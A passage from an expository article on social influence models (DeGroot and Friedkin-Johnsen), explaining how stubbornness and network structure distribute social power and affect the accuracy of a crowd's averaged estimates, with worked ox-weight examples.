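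The average moves toward its final value gradually. In a group with equal weights, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final average by the group's average susceptibility, here 0.81. The average is 1,204 lb after one round, 1,210 after two and 1,228 after ten. If the ten people revise their guesses only twice, about a third of the shift occurs.

If people give equal weight to everyone else and none to themselves, as in the three-person example, power is instead proportional to $(1-a_i)/(n-1+a_i)$. This gives 5/7, 2/7 and 0 for the three people. For the ten people, the immovable person's power rises to 0.55 and the final average rises to 1,234 lb. The difference between the two formulas is negligible in large groups.

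A group may also meet repeatedly, with each person now attached to the opinion they held at the end of the previous meeting. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives each person's social power after a long series of such meetings. With equal weights, this power is proportional to $(1-a_i)/a_i$, which favours stubborn people more than a single meeting does. If the tenth person had a stubbornness of 0.5 instead of 1, their power would be 0.36 after one meeting and 0.5 after many. The average would be 1,219 lb after the first meeting, and all ten people would eventually agree on 1,230 lb. If the tenth person never moved, everybody would eventually agree on 1,270 lb.

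### What changes in a large crowd

Suppose a group has 787 people, as many as Galton had usable cards. All but one have a stubbornness of 0.1, and the last never moves from a guess 300 lb above the average of the others. Total stubbornness is 79.6, so the immovable person's power is $1/79.6$, which is ten times anyone else's but only about 1.3 percent. The group's average rises by $(1/79.6 - 1/787)\times 300$, or about 3.4 lb.

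A large crowd gives no such protection against a stubborn faction. If a fraction $p$ of the group never moves and the rest have stubbornness $s$, the faction's combined power is $p/[p+(1-p)s]$, which does not depend on the size of the group. Suppose 79 of the 787 people never move and their guesses average 1,270 lb, while the others' guesses average 1,190 lb. The group's average rises from 1,198 to 1,232 lb, just as it did with ten people. The faction has this effect because its members err in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the errors would mostly cancel.

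A larger group doesn't reduce a stubborn person's influence either if everyone else is fully susceptible. That person has all the stubbornness in the group, so they alone determine its final average, whether there are ten people or ten million. As in the earlier example with two people, even a stubbornness of 0.01 is eventually enough.

However, the wait is much longer in a large crowd, with more rounds of revision than any real crowd goes through. With 787 people, equal weights and one immovable member, the distance between the group's average and that member's guess takes about 545 rounds to halve. If the member's stubbornness is 0.01, it takes about 54,500 rounds.

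The network can give one person nearly as much power even when the followers aren't fully susceptible. Suppose the other 786 people keep their stubbornness of 0.1 but listen only to the immovable person. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) describes this star-shaped network as the most unequal case. Each follower has only the minimum power that their stubbornness guarantees, $(1-a_i)/n$, and the centre has the rest, which is 0.90. A centre's guess 300 lb above the others therefore shifts the average by 270 lb instead of 3.4 lb. The average shifts quickly because every follower hears the centre's guess directly in the first round.

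The table compares these groups. Everyone who can move has a stubbornness of 0.1, except in the fourth row, where the followers have none. The gap is the distance between the immovable guesses and the average of the rest.

| Group | Gap (lb) | Power of the immovable | Shift (lb) | Effective number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 1 immovable | 80 | 0.53 | 34 | 3.3 |
| 787 people, 1 immovable | 300 | 0.013 | 3.4 | 715 |
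| 787 people, 79 immovable | 80 | 0.53 | 34 | 261 |
| 787 people, 1 immovable, the rest fully susceptible | 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| 787 people who all listen only to 1 immovable person | 300 | 0.90 | 270 | 1.2 |

### Bias, noise and spread

A shift in one conversation does not show that stubbornness biases groups. To separate the two, take each first guess as $\theta+\delta_i+\varepsilon_i$ again, with bias $\delta_i$ and random error $\varepsilon_i$. Because the powers sum to 1, the error of the final average is $\sum_i x_i\delta_i + \sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i$. If the random errors are independent and the powers are fixed in advance, then

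$$E\big[(\bar y(\infty)-\theta)^2\big] = \Big(\sum_i x_i\delta_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

As before, the first term is the squared collective bias and the second is the variance, or noise. If nobody is biased, the first term is zero however unequal the powers are. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) derive this result in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* for any process whose final opinions are weighted averages of the first guesses. The expected final average is still $\theta$, and only the variance changes. Razaq and Altafini call such a process "mean accurate".

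Suppose the ten people's guesses are independent and unbiased, each with a standard deviation of 60 lb. The plain average of their first guesses is typically off by 19 lb, and the final average by 33 lb. Over many oxen, the immovable person would typically shift the average by about 27 lb, up as often as down, so a shift of 34 lb would not be unusual.

The same 34 lb could also be a bias. Suppose the immovable person overestimates every ox by 72 lb and the other nine always guess 8 lb too low. The collective bias is then zero before influence and 34 lb after it, for every ox. In general, influence changes the collective bias by $\sum_i (x_i-\frac1n)\delta_i$, so it has no effect on a bias that everyone shares. If each of the ten people guesses 15 lb too high on average, the expected final average is 15 lb too high for any set of powers.

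The difference matters most in large crowds. With 787 independent, unbiased guesses and 79 immovable people, the noise in the average rises from 2.1 lb to 3.7 lb, a barely noticeable increase. But if those 79 people have a bias 80 lb higher than everyone else's, the collective bias changes by 34 lb. Adding more people in the same proportions would reduce the noise further but would not change the bias.

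The powers must also be unrelated to the random errors. Imagine a very large crowd with equal weights in which half the people happen to guess 60 lb too high and half 60 lb too low. Nobody is biased, since each person was equally likely to err either way. But those who guessed high feel surer of themselves and have a stubbornness of 0.3, while the others have 0.1. The final average is

$$\frac{0.3\times 60 - 0.1\times 60}{0.3+0.1} = 30\ \text{lb}$$

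too high. If confidence always follows high guesses in this way, the error will recur with every ox. With the same two levels of stubbornness, but no link between stubbornness and guesses, the errors would cancel.

Razaq and Altafini extend the result for unbiased guesses to groups in which people give negative weight to opinions they distrust. Some members can then have negative power, so a higher guess from them lowers the group's average. If each person's weights sum to 1 and the opinions settle, unbiased guesses still lead to an unbiased average. The average is generally biased if hostility divides the group into two camps that settle on opposite sides of zero.

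Spread is how far apart people's opinions are within one group. It differs from both bias and noise, and the group can see it without knowing the true weight. For simplicity, suppose all nine movable people guess exactly 1,190 lb. The standard deviation of the ten first guesses is 24 lb. After influence, the nine hold about 1,228 lb and the tenth still holds 1,270 lb, so the standard deviation has fallen to 12.6 lb. Meanwhile, the error of the average has risen from zero to 34 lb, but the group can't see that error, so the discussion would look like progress to them.

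### Groups whose average does not move

The group's average stays exactly where it started if everyone has the same susceptibility $a$ and the columns of $W$ sum to 1 as well as the rows. The second condition means that every person's opinion receives the same total weight from the group, so the average of what people hear equals the average of what people think. In the first round, the new average is $a\,\bar y(0) + (1-a)\,\bar y(0)$, which equals $\bar y(0)$, and the same happens in every later round.

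The people can still disagree. If all three people in the earlier example have a susceptibility of 0.5, and each still divides their attention equally between the other two, their guesses of 1,300, 1,200 and 1,100 lb become 1,240, 1,200 and 1,160 lb. The average stays at 1,200 lb, whereas it rose to 1,271 lb when their susceptibilities were 0, 0.5 and 1.

A group's average can still shift when everyone is equally stubborn. In the DeGroot example, the two people who guessed 1,150 and 1,250 lb had powers of 2/3 and 1/3, because the second listened to the first more than the first listened to the second. If both now have a susceptibility of 0.5, the first person's power falls to 0.56. The unequal attention still lowers the average, from 1,200 to 1,194 lb, but by less than it did without stubbornness.

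Unequal stubbornness can remove it entirely. Tian, Fontan and colleagues state the condition for equal power using the ratio of susceptibility to stubbornness, $r_i = a_i/(1-a_i)$. With fixed weights and nobody fully susceptible, everyone has a power of $1/n$ exactly when

$$\sum_j w_{ji}\,r_j = r_i \quad \text{for every person } i$$

For these two people, the first person's ratio must be twice the second's, so the person who gets more attention has to be less stubborn. Susceptibilities of 2/3 and 1/2 satisfy this condition. The opinions then settle at 1,172 and 1,228 lb, and the average remains 1,200 lb.

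### Where lost power goes

The powers always sum to 1, so when one person's power falls, someone else's must rise. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as power flowing between people. Everyone starts with $1/n$ of the power. Each person keeps a fraction $1-a_i$ of whatever power reaches them and passes on the rest, dividing it among the people they listen to in proportion to the weights $w_{ij}$. A person's social power is the total they have kept once the flow stops.

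In the three-person example, everyone starts with 1/3. Person 1 keeps everything that arrives. Person 2 keeps half and sends a quarter to each of the others. Person 3 keeps nothing and sends half to each of the others. By the end, person 2 has received a total of 4/7, including the initial 1/3, and kept half of it, which is the 2/7 from before. This is the random walk from the previous section, started from a person chosen at random.

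The same work proves what happens when one person becomes more susceptible while everything else stays fixed. If all the susceptibilities are strictly between 0 and 1, that person's power falls and nobody else's does. For any other person $j$, the rate of gain is

$$\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial a_i} = \frac{x_i\,V_{ij}}{a_i(1-a_i)}$$

(The statement of the result has $x_i$ where it should have $x_j$, as in the proof.) The gains are proportional to $V_{ij}$, the weight of person $j$'s first guess in person $i$'s final opinion. Someone who yields more therefore gives power to the people whose guesses already shape their opinion, including people they have never met whose views reach them through others.

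A person whose stubbornness stays the same can still gain power when someone else becomes less stubborn. If one of the nine movable people in the ten-person group becomes fully susceptible, the group's total stubbornness falls from 1.9 to 1.8, and the immovable person's power rises from 0.53 to 0.56.

An immovable person can also block the transfer of power. Suppose Ann listens only to Ben, and Ben listens only to Carol. If Ben is partly susceptible and Ann becomes more susceptible, Ben and Carol both gain power. If Ben never moves, Carol's guess can't reach Ann through him, so Ben gains all the power Ann loses.

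Combining all these gains and losses gives a simple rule for the group's average. A small increase in person $i$'s susceptibility changes the average at the rate

$$\frac{x_i\,\big(y_i(\infty)-y_i(0)\big)}{a_i(1-a_i)}$$

Making one person more susceptible to influence moves the group's average in the direction that person has already moved from their first guess. For example, if influence has pulled someone's estimate up, making them more susceptible raises the average, and making them more stubborn lowers it.

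## When social influence makes a crowd more or less accurate

Stubbornness shifts weight from some people's first guesses to others'. The group's average becomes more accurate if the weight goes to the right people in the right amounts, and less accurate otherwise. Very large crowds are the simplest case because they only need to avoid giving any one person too much weight.

### Very large crowds

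Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study DeGroot groups whose members start with independent guesses centred on the true value. They compare the opinions that larger and larger groups settle on after talking, and call the groups "wise" if everyone's final opinion converges to the truth as group size increases.

This happens if and only if the largest social power in the group shrinks to zero. Call the largest power $x_{\max}$, and suppose that every person's variance lies between $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$. Then

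$$x_{\max}^2\,\sigma_{\min}^2 \;\le\; \sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2 \;\le\; x_{\max}\,\sigma_{\max}^2$$

The middle term is the variance of the consensus. It cannot be smaller than the most powerful person's contribution, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because $\sum_i x_i^2$ is at most $x_{\max}\sum_i x_i$, and the powers sum to 1. The variance therefore goes to zero exactly when $x_{\max}$ does.

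If all ties are mutual and people divide their attention equally among their neighbours, a person's power is their number of ties divided by the sum of everyone's ties. Suppose one person is tied to everybody else, and each of the others has ten ties, including the one to that person. The popular person's power is 1/11 whether the crowd has a hundred members or a million, so the crowd is not wise.

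A small group can do the same damage. Suppose everyone outside a group of $q$ people gives it at least a share $\alpha$ of their attention, directly or through others. If the group's combined power is $x_B$, the outsiders hold $1-x_B$ and pass at least $\alpha(1-x_B)$ of it to the group. In a consensus, passing power along leaves everyone's power unchanged, so $x_B \ge \alpha(1-x_B)$, or $x_B \ge \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For example, if everyone gives a tenth of their attention to three commentators combined, the commentators hold at least 1/11 of the power. The consensus is then no more precise than the plain average of 363 equally noisy guesses, however large the crowd.

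Golub and Jackson also give conditions that guarantee wisdom. Roughly, no small group may receive far more attention than it gives, and small groups must pay enough attention to the rest of society. How quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether it is wise.

These results assume that everyone starts with a guess. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that the group's estimate may then reflect only a fraction of the available guesses, even in a network where it would otherwise reflect all of them.

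### Large crowds with stubborn members

The same inequality applies to the final average in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, because its variance is also $\sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2$. If everyone gives equal weight to all current opinions and has a stubbornness of at least 0.1, nobody's power can exceed $10/n$, so the average of independent, unbiased guesses converges to the truth as the crowd grows. This is true even of the crowd in which a tenth of the members never move, because their combined power stays at 0.53 while each one's share shrinks towards zero. The star-shaped network fails the condition because its centre has a power of about 0.9 at any size.

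Stubbornness can also leave individual members inaccurate when the crowd's average is accurate. Each person's first guess has a weight of at least their stubbornness, $1-a_i$, in their final opinion. If a person's stubbornness is 0.1 and first guesses have a standard deviation of 60 lb, their final opinion will typically be off by at least 6 lb, even if the crowd's average is exact. A Friedkin-Johnsen crowd whose members all keep some minimum stubbornness therefore can't be wise in Golub and Jackson's sense, which requires every member to converge to the truth.

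Whether a crowd is wise can depend on whether we let the number of rounds or the size of the crowd grow first. A fully susceptible crowd with equal weights is wise, but a single slightly stubborn member makes it unwise at any size, because that member eventually holds all the power, though this can take tens of thousands of rounds. If we fix the number of rounds and let the crowd grow, the stubborn person's power shrinks to zero. After 50 rounds, even someone who never moves has a power of only about 6 percent in a crowd of 787, and less than 0.1 percent in a crowd a hundred times larger. The second calculation is more relevant to real crowds, which revise their guesses a few times at most.

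### Comparing a group before and after influence

A crowd can converge to the truth as it grows even though influence makes it less accurate at every size. In the crowd of 787, the tenth who never changed their guesses raised the typical random error from 2.1 to 3.7 lb. Tian, Wang and Bullo therefore compare each finite group's final average with the plain average of its first guesses. If the first guesses are independent and unbiased, the final average has variance $\sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2$ and the plain average has variance $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/n^2$. Influence *improves* the group's wisdom if the final average has the smaller variance, and *undermines* it if the larger. It *optimizes* the group's wisdom if no other set of powers would make the final variance smaller. These definitions also apply to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If influence improves a group's wisdom at every size, and the variances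 of the first guesses stay below some limit, the final average also converges to the truth as the group grows.

The criterion applies to the group's average, and influence can make that average less accurate while making members' own estimates more accurate. In the ten-person group with one immovable member, influence raised the typical error of the average from 19 to 33 lb, but it reduced the typical error of each other member's estimate from 60 to 31 lb. Those nine people are right to listen, but someone who wants the best estimate from the group would do better to collect the guesses before the discussion.

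### The best weights

The best powers are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, so someone with half the variance should have twice the power. To prove this, let $S=\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2$ and $x_i^*=1/(S\sigma_i^2)$, and write any other set of powers as $x_i = x_i^*+d_i$. Both sets sum to 1, so the differences $d_i$ sum to zero. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i x_i^2\sigma_i^2 = \sum_i (x_i^*)^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_i x_i^*\sigma_i^2 d_i + \sum_i d_i^2\sigma_i^2 = \frac1S + \sum_i (x_i-x_i^*)^2\sigma_i^2$$

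The first sum equals $1/S$. The middle sum is zero because $x_i^*\sigma_i^2$ equals $1/S$ for every person and the $d_i$ sum to zero. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $x_i=x_i^*$ for every person.

The last sum measures how far the powers are from the best ones, counting differences more heavily for noisier people. Influence improves the average if, by this measure, the powers it produces are closer to the best ones than equal powers are. If everyone is equally accurate, equal powers are best, so any inequality makes the average noisier.

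The table gives the variance of the average for two groups of three people.

| Powers | Variances 1, 4, 9 | Variances 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| Proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$ | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Half each to the two most accurate | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| All to the most accurate | 1 | 1 |
| All to the least accurate | 9 | 3 |

If three people's estimates have variances of 1, 4 and 9, their plain average has a variance of $14/9$, or about 1.56. The best powers are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, which reduce the variance to $1/(1+\frac14+\frac19)$, or about 0.73. The most accurate person alone also beats the plain average. For variances of 1, 2 and 3, the best powers are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and the most accurate person alone does worse than the plain average, because the other two are accurate enough for equal weighting to reduce the variance.

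### Too much power for the right person

Moving a small amount of power from person $j$ to person $i$ changes the variance at the rate $2(x_i\sigma_i^2-x_j\sigma_j^2)$. If they start with equal power and person $i$ is more accurate, the move reduces the variance. The benefit shrinks as $x_i$ grows and $x_j$ falls, reaching zero when $x_i/x_j=\sigma_j^2/\sigma_i^2$, and any further transfer increases the variance.

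This leads to a sufficient condition that Tian, Wang and Bullo call gap-consistency. Influence improves the average if people differ in accuracy, more accurate people have more power, and for any two people the ratio of the more accurate person's power to the other's is no larger than the inverse ratio of their variances. Powers that exceed this limit may still help. For example, suppose three people have variances of 1, 2 and 3, and the second and third share their power in the best proportion, 3 to 2. The best power for the first person is 0.55, but influence still improves the average at any higher power below 0.78.

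There is no such tradeoff when power goes to less accurate people. If person $i$ is less accurate than person $j$ and already has at least as much power, then $x_i\sigma_i^2$ exceeds $x_j\sigma_j^2$, and shifting power from $j$ to $i$ makes the average noisier. Tian, Wang and Bullo prove that unequal powers always undermine the group if the ranking by power is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

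A Friedkin-Johnsen group can become more accurate and then less accurate during one conversation. Suppose three people whose initial estimates have variances of 1, 2 and 3 give equal weight to all three current opinions. The most accurate person never moves, and the other two have a stubbornness of 0.1.

| Rounds | Power of the most accurate person | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
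| 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Final | 0.83 | 0.73 |

After one round, the average is almost as accurate as the best possible weighted average of the first guesses. By the fifth round, it is less accurate than the plain average of the first guesses. The group would do best to stop talking after one round, even though its most stubborn member is also its most accurate.

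In the ten-person group, the immovable person has ten times as much power as each of the others, which is best if that person's variance is a tenth of theirs. If the others' standard deviation is 60 lb, the immovable person's would then be 19 lb, and influence would reduce the typical error of the average from 18 to 14 lb. If the immovable person's standard deviation is 40 lb, they are still clearly the best guesser in the group, but influence raises the typical error from 18 to 23 lb. Influence makes the average more accurate only if the immovable person's standard deviation is below about 30 lb.

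In some groups, social influence improves the estimate as long as power and accuracy have the same order, whatever the exact amounts of power. This holds if the most accurate person's estimate and the plain averages of the top two, the top three and so on all have lower variance than the plain average of the whole group. Any set of powers in the right order is a mixture of these equal shares, and a mixture of estimates never has more variance than the same mixture of their variances. A group with variances of 1, 4 and 9 passes this test, but one with variances of 1, 2 and 3 fails. In a crowd of 787, the best guesser would need a variance below 1/787 of the crowd's average variance to beat the average of everyone, so most real crowds would fail.

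Ranking people's power by their accuracy isn't always necessary either. In another of Tian, Wang and Bullo's examples, four people have variances of 3, 24, 20 and 2, and the plain average has a variance of 3.06. If the first and fourth people share all the power equally, the variance falls to 1.25. If the first person has all of it, the variance is 3, still slightly better than the plain average, even though the more accurate fourth person has no power.

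### Susceptibility in the two models

Tian, Wang and Bullo's results on social power cover the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but they derive the susceptibility results only for the DeGroot model with self-weights. In that model, a person's susceptibility is $\gamma_i=1-w_{ii}$, the weight they give to other people's current opinions.

In that model, if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly,

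$$x_i \;\propto\; \frac{c_i}{\gamma_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the person's centrality, the power they would have in a consensus if the self-weights were zero and people divided all their attention among others in the same proportions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, if nobody is fully susceptible,

$$x_i = (1-a_i)\Big[\frac1n + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{a_j\,x_j}{1-a_j}\Big]$$

This equation describes the flow of power from the previous section, and the bracket contains the power that reaches person $i$. Each person's power depends on other people's, so calculating even one person's power typically requires all the model's parameters, as Tian, Fontan and colleagues point out.

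In both models, lowering one person's susceptibility raises their power, but by different amounts, because the DeGroot formula has no counterpart to the initial share of $1/n$. Making everyone a tenth as susceptible doesn't change the powers in a DeGroot group. In a Friedkin-Johnsen group, it keeps everyone closer to their first guess and moves the powers towards $1/n$.

The next table shows the effect for three people with variances of 1, 4 and 9, each of whom gives the other two equal weight. The Friedkin-Johnsen group has no self-weights. The last row is for a long series of Friedkin-Johnsen discussions.

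| Process | Variance with susceptibilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | Variance with susceptibilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 1.556 | 1.556 |
| DeGroot | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, one discussion | 0.874 | 1.449 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, many discussions | 0.800 | 0.735 |

Setting susceptibilities proportional to the variances is exactly right for the DeGroot group because everyone in it has the same centrality. This helps less in a single Friedkin-Johnsen discussion, and barely helps when all three people are very stubborn.

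In some experiments, the more accurate people were also harder to influence. Tian, Wang and Bullo show that this pattern does not guarantee that a DeGroot group becomes more accurate, because centrality can outweigh it. Suppose three people have variances of 1, 2 and 3 and susceptibilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the more accurate people yield less. The least accurate person is at the centre of a star network and listens to the other two, who listen only to the centre. This position gives the least accurate person a power of 0.43, and the variance of the average rises from 0.67 to 0.78.

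With the same people, network and susceptibilities, the crowd does slightly better under the Friedkin-Johnsen model without self-weights. The centre's power is only 0.35, and the variance falls from 0.667 to 0.664. The change is tiny, but it has the opposite sign from the change in the other model, so a result about who should be susceptible in one model may not hold in the other.

### Correlated guesses

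So far the errors have been independent. If every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, and everyone has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the final average is $\sigma^2[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i x_i^2]$. Equal powers still give the smallest variance, but concentrated power does relatively less harm because the crowd has less independent information to lose. With a correlation of 0.1, influence raises the ten-person group's typical error from 26 to 37 lb, an increase of 40 percent, compared with 74 percent when the errors are independent.

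When some people's errors are more correlated than others', unequal power can improve the group's estimate even if everyone is equally accurate. Razaq and Altafini show this with three people who each have a variance of 1. The first two always make the same error, and the third's is independent. The plain average has a variance of 0.56 because it counts the shared error twice. Powers of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 reduce the variance to 0.5. A stubborn outsider could therefore improve the estimate of a like-minded group without knowing any more than its members do.

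In general, if the matrix of variances and covariances, $\Sigma$, has an inverse, the best powers are proportional to the row sums of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Some of these can be negative. In one of Razaq and Altafini's examples, two people have variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. The second person tends to err in the same direction as the first, but by about five times as much. So if the second person's guess is far above the first's, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is below both. The best powers are 1.19 and −0.19, which give a variance of 0.48, compared with 20.5 for the plain average.

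The ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model cannot produce negative powers, so the lowest variance it can reach for these two people is 2, when the first has all the power. With any two people, it is best to give the more accurate one all the power whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If one person's standard deviation is 30 lb and the other's is 60 lb, and the correlation is above 0.5, giving the less accurate person's guess any positive weight makes the average less accurate than the other person's guess alone.

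### Negative influence

Distrust can give a person negative power, which the ordinary model rules out. Razaq and Altafini describe a three-person DeGroot group in which the first person's power is −0.12 and the others' are 0.78 and 0.34. If the first person's variance is 6 and the others' are 1, influence reduces the variance of the average from 0.89 to 0.80. The average improves mainly because the noisiest guess gets little weight. When errors are independent, the best powers are all positive. The group would therefore do better to ignore the first person than to move away from them, and it would do best to listen to them a little.

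If everyone's variance is 1, the same network more than doubles the variance, from 0.33 to 0.73.

Hostility can also make a falling variance misleading, because comparing variances is a valid test of accuracy only while the group's average remains unbiased. In another example, the true value is 5 and a Friedkin-Johnsen group contains two opposed camps. Influence reduces the variance of the group's average from 1.44 to 0.27 but centres the average on 2.2, so the group would give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

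### Repeated discussions

One discussion can make a crowd's average more accurate, while a series of discussions makes it less accurate than it was at the start. Razaq and Altafini give an example in which one Friedkin-Johnsen discussion lowers the variance of the average from 1 to 0.74, but a long series raises it to 1.75. Their example includes negative influence, but the reversal can also happen without it.

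Suppose three people's estimates have variances of 1, 2 and 3, and their stubbornness is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Each gives equal weight to all current opinions. After one discussion, the most accurate person has a power of 0.47, and the variance of the group's average has fallen from 0.67 to 0.57. Over many discussions, power becomes proportional to stubbornness divided by susceptibility, so that person's power rises to 0.82 and the group's variance rises to 0.71. A level of stubbornness that improves accuracy in a single meeting can therefore be too high for a committee that meets every week.

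### People who adjust their own self-confidence

The best powers depend on how accurate each person is, which an outsider may not know. Como and colleagues study what happens when people choose their own self-confidence. In their version of the DeGroot model, each person divides their attention among others in fixed proportions, but chooses the extra weight $z_i$ to put on their own current opinion to try to minimize the variance of their own final estimate.

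As long as nobody chooses $z_i=1$, the group reaches a consensus. Everyone then holds the same final estimate, so what is best for one person is best for all. The equilibria without fully stubborn people are exactly the choices that satisfy

$$1-z_i = \alpha\,\pi_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the person's centrality in the fixed network, and $\alpha$ is any positive number small enough that no $z_i$ is negative. Power is proportional to $\pi_i/(1-z_i)$, and therefore to $1/\sigma_i^2$. Como and colleagues prove that if people adjust one at a time in random order, the group converges to these equilibria from any starting point with probability 1.

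One numerical example has four people whose estimates have standard deviations of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. The third person is the least accurate but the most central. If everyone starts with a self-confidence of 0.5, influence raises the variance of the group's average from 0.0283, the value for the plain average of their initial estimates, to 0.0298. After they adjust their self-confidence, the variance falls to 0.0272. In one simulation, their self-confidence settled at 0.67, 0.72, 0.43 and 0.71. The second person was only the third most accurate but ended up the most self-confident, because higher self-confidence was needed to offset their low centrality.

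If exactly one person in such a group were completely stubborn, that person would have all the influence over the group's final estimate. But they would get a better estimate by listening to others, so this is not an equilibrium. Other equilibria with completely stubborn people can exist, but only if at least two people are equally accurate, and random adjustment eventually moves the group out of them.

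The result assumes that each person chooses well by taking account of everyone else's accuracy, centrality and self-confidence, which few people could know. It also assumes that the group reaches a consensus. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people end up with different estimates, so the stubbornness that is best for one person's estimate may not be best for the group's average.

### Biased people who learn whom to trust

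People might instead learn from experience who tends to be right. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, models a group that discusses one topic after another under the DeGroot rule. After each topic, the group learns the truth, and everyone adds a fixed amount to the weight they give to each person who came within a set distance of it. Eger lets some people be biased, considering it largely implausible that everyone's first guess is unbiased, as Golub and Jackson assume.

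If nobody is biased, the consensus converges to the truth as topics accumulate and the group grows. With biased members, the consensus is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased first guesses, and it can be arbitrarily far from the truth if enough people are biased. Eger finds some conditions under which the group still reaches the truth, but these are improbable or require people to place a high enough value on being right.

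Rewarding past accuracy does not remove the bias, because a biased person can be close to the truth more often than an unbiased one. Suppose half of a very large crowd is unbiased with a standard deviation of 60 lb, and the other half guesses 15 lb too high on average with a standard deviation of 20 lb. If the errors follow normal distributions, the unbiased people come within 20 lb of the truth 26 percent of the time, and the biased people 56 percent. Someone who could consult only one person should choose a biased one. But in a large crowd, averaging cancels the random errors but not the bias, so the best estimate is the average of the unbiased half alone.

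If people earn trust through their first guesses, the biased half eventually gets 68 percent of the weight. The consensus is then 10.2 lb too high, compared with 7.5 lb for the plain average. Shrinking the distance that counts as "close" towards zero would make this slightly worse, raising the biased half's share to 69 percent. If people earn trust through their final opinions instead, everyone in a consensus gets the same credit, so the weights become equal and the error returns to 7.5 lb.

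## Measuring stubbornness and testing the model on people

The calculations so far have treated everyone's susceptibility and weights as known, but in a real group we have to estimate them. People first write down private estimates, because a first guess that others have already influenced would hide part of their effect. The experimenter then controls, or at least records, whose estimates each person sees. After people have revised their estimates several times, preferably on several questions, we fit the model.

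We also need people to report their opinions as numbers, not as yes-or-no answers. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) deals with data in which people report only whether their opinion is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't show up in the data.

### One revision

Let $s_i$ be the social average, the weighted average of the first guesses that person $i$ takes into account. After one round, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives $y_i(1) = a_i s_i + (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$. Subtracting $y_i(0)$ from both sides and dividing by the distance to the social average gives

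$$a_i = \frac{y_i(1)-y_i(0)}{s_i-y_i(0)}$$

Suppose someone guesses that an ox weighs 1,100 lb, sees three other guesses that average 1,250 lb, and revises to 1,160 lb. They have moved 60 lb of the 150 lb between their first guess and that average, so their susceptibility is 0.4 and their stubbornness is 0.6.

This assumes that the social average leaves out the person's own guess. If the person instead gives equal weight to all four current opinions, including their own, the social average is 1,212.5 lb and the same answers give a susceptibility of 0.53. We can't tell which is right from one revision, because in the first round a person's current opinion and first guess are the same number.

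Psychologists who study advice call the same ratio the "weight of advice". *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research, which finds that people usually end up between their own first judgment and other people's, but closer to their own.

### Small distances and random slips

The ratio becomes unreliable when the first guess is already near the social average. If the person had started at 1,245 lb and revised to 1,240 lb, their susceptibility would be −1. If revised answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 lb, the resulting error in the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.07 when the first guess is 150 lb from the average and 2 when it is 5 lb away.

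Averaging the ratios from several questions therefore gives far too much weight to the least informative ones. It is better to fit a single susceptibility to all the questions by least squares:

$$\hat a_i = \frac{\sum_k d_k m_k}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

Here $d_k$ is the person's distance from the social average on question $k$, and $m_k$ is their movement towards it. For distances of 150, 80 and 5 lb and movements of 60, 28 and −5 lb, the ratios $m_k/d_k$ average −0.08, but the fitted susceptibility is 0.39.

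Slips in the first guess cause a different error. Someone whose first answer was unusually low for them will probably give a higher one next time, even if they ignore everyone else. Suppose these slips have a standard deviation of 20 lb, and the person's usual answers are typically 60 lb from the social average. A person who ignores everyone else would then have an apparent susceptibility of $20^2/(60^2+20^2)$, or 0.1. Researchers can measure this effect with a control group that answers twice without seeing other guesses.

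Some people really move away from the group's average or overshoot it. If someone's ratio stays below 0 or above 1 across many questions where they started far from the average, no susceptibility the model allows fits them. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found a small fraction of negative values, but they suspect these came from people whose guesses were often close to the group's average.

Evidence that susceptibility changes with the distance between opinions would also count against the model. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) compares the Friedkin-Johnsen model with Deffuant and Weisbuch's bounded-confidence model, in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards another's opinion if the gap is below a threshold, and otherwise stays put. An experimenter can distinguish the two by showing people opinions at many distances from their own and measuring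 the ratio of shift to distance. This ratio should stay constant under the Friedkin-Johnsen model and drop to zero beyond the threshold under the bounded-confidence model.

### Attachment or slowness

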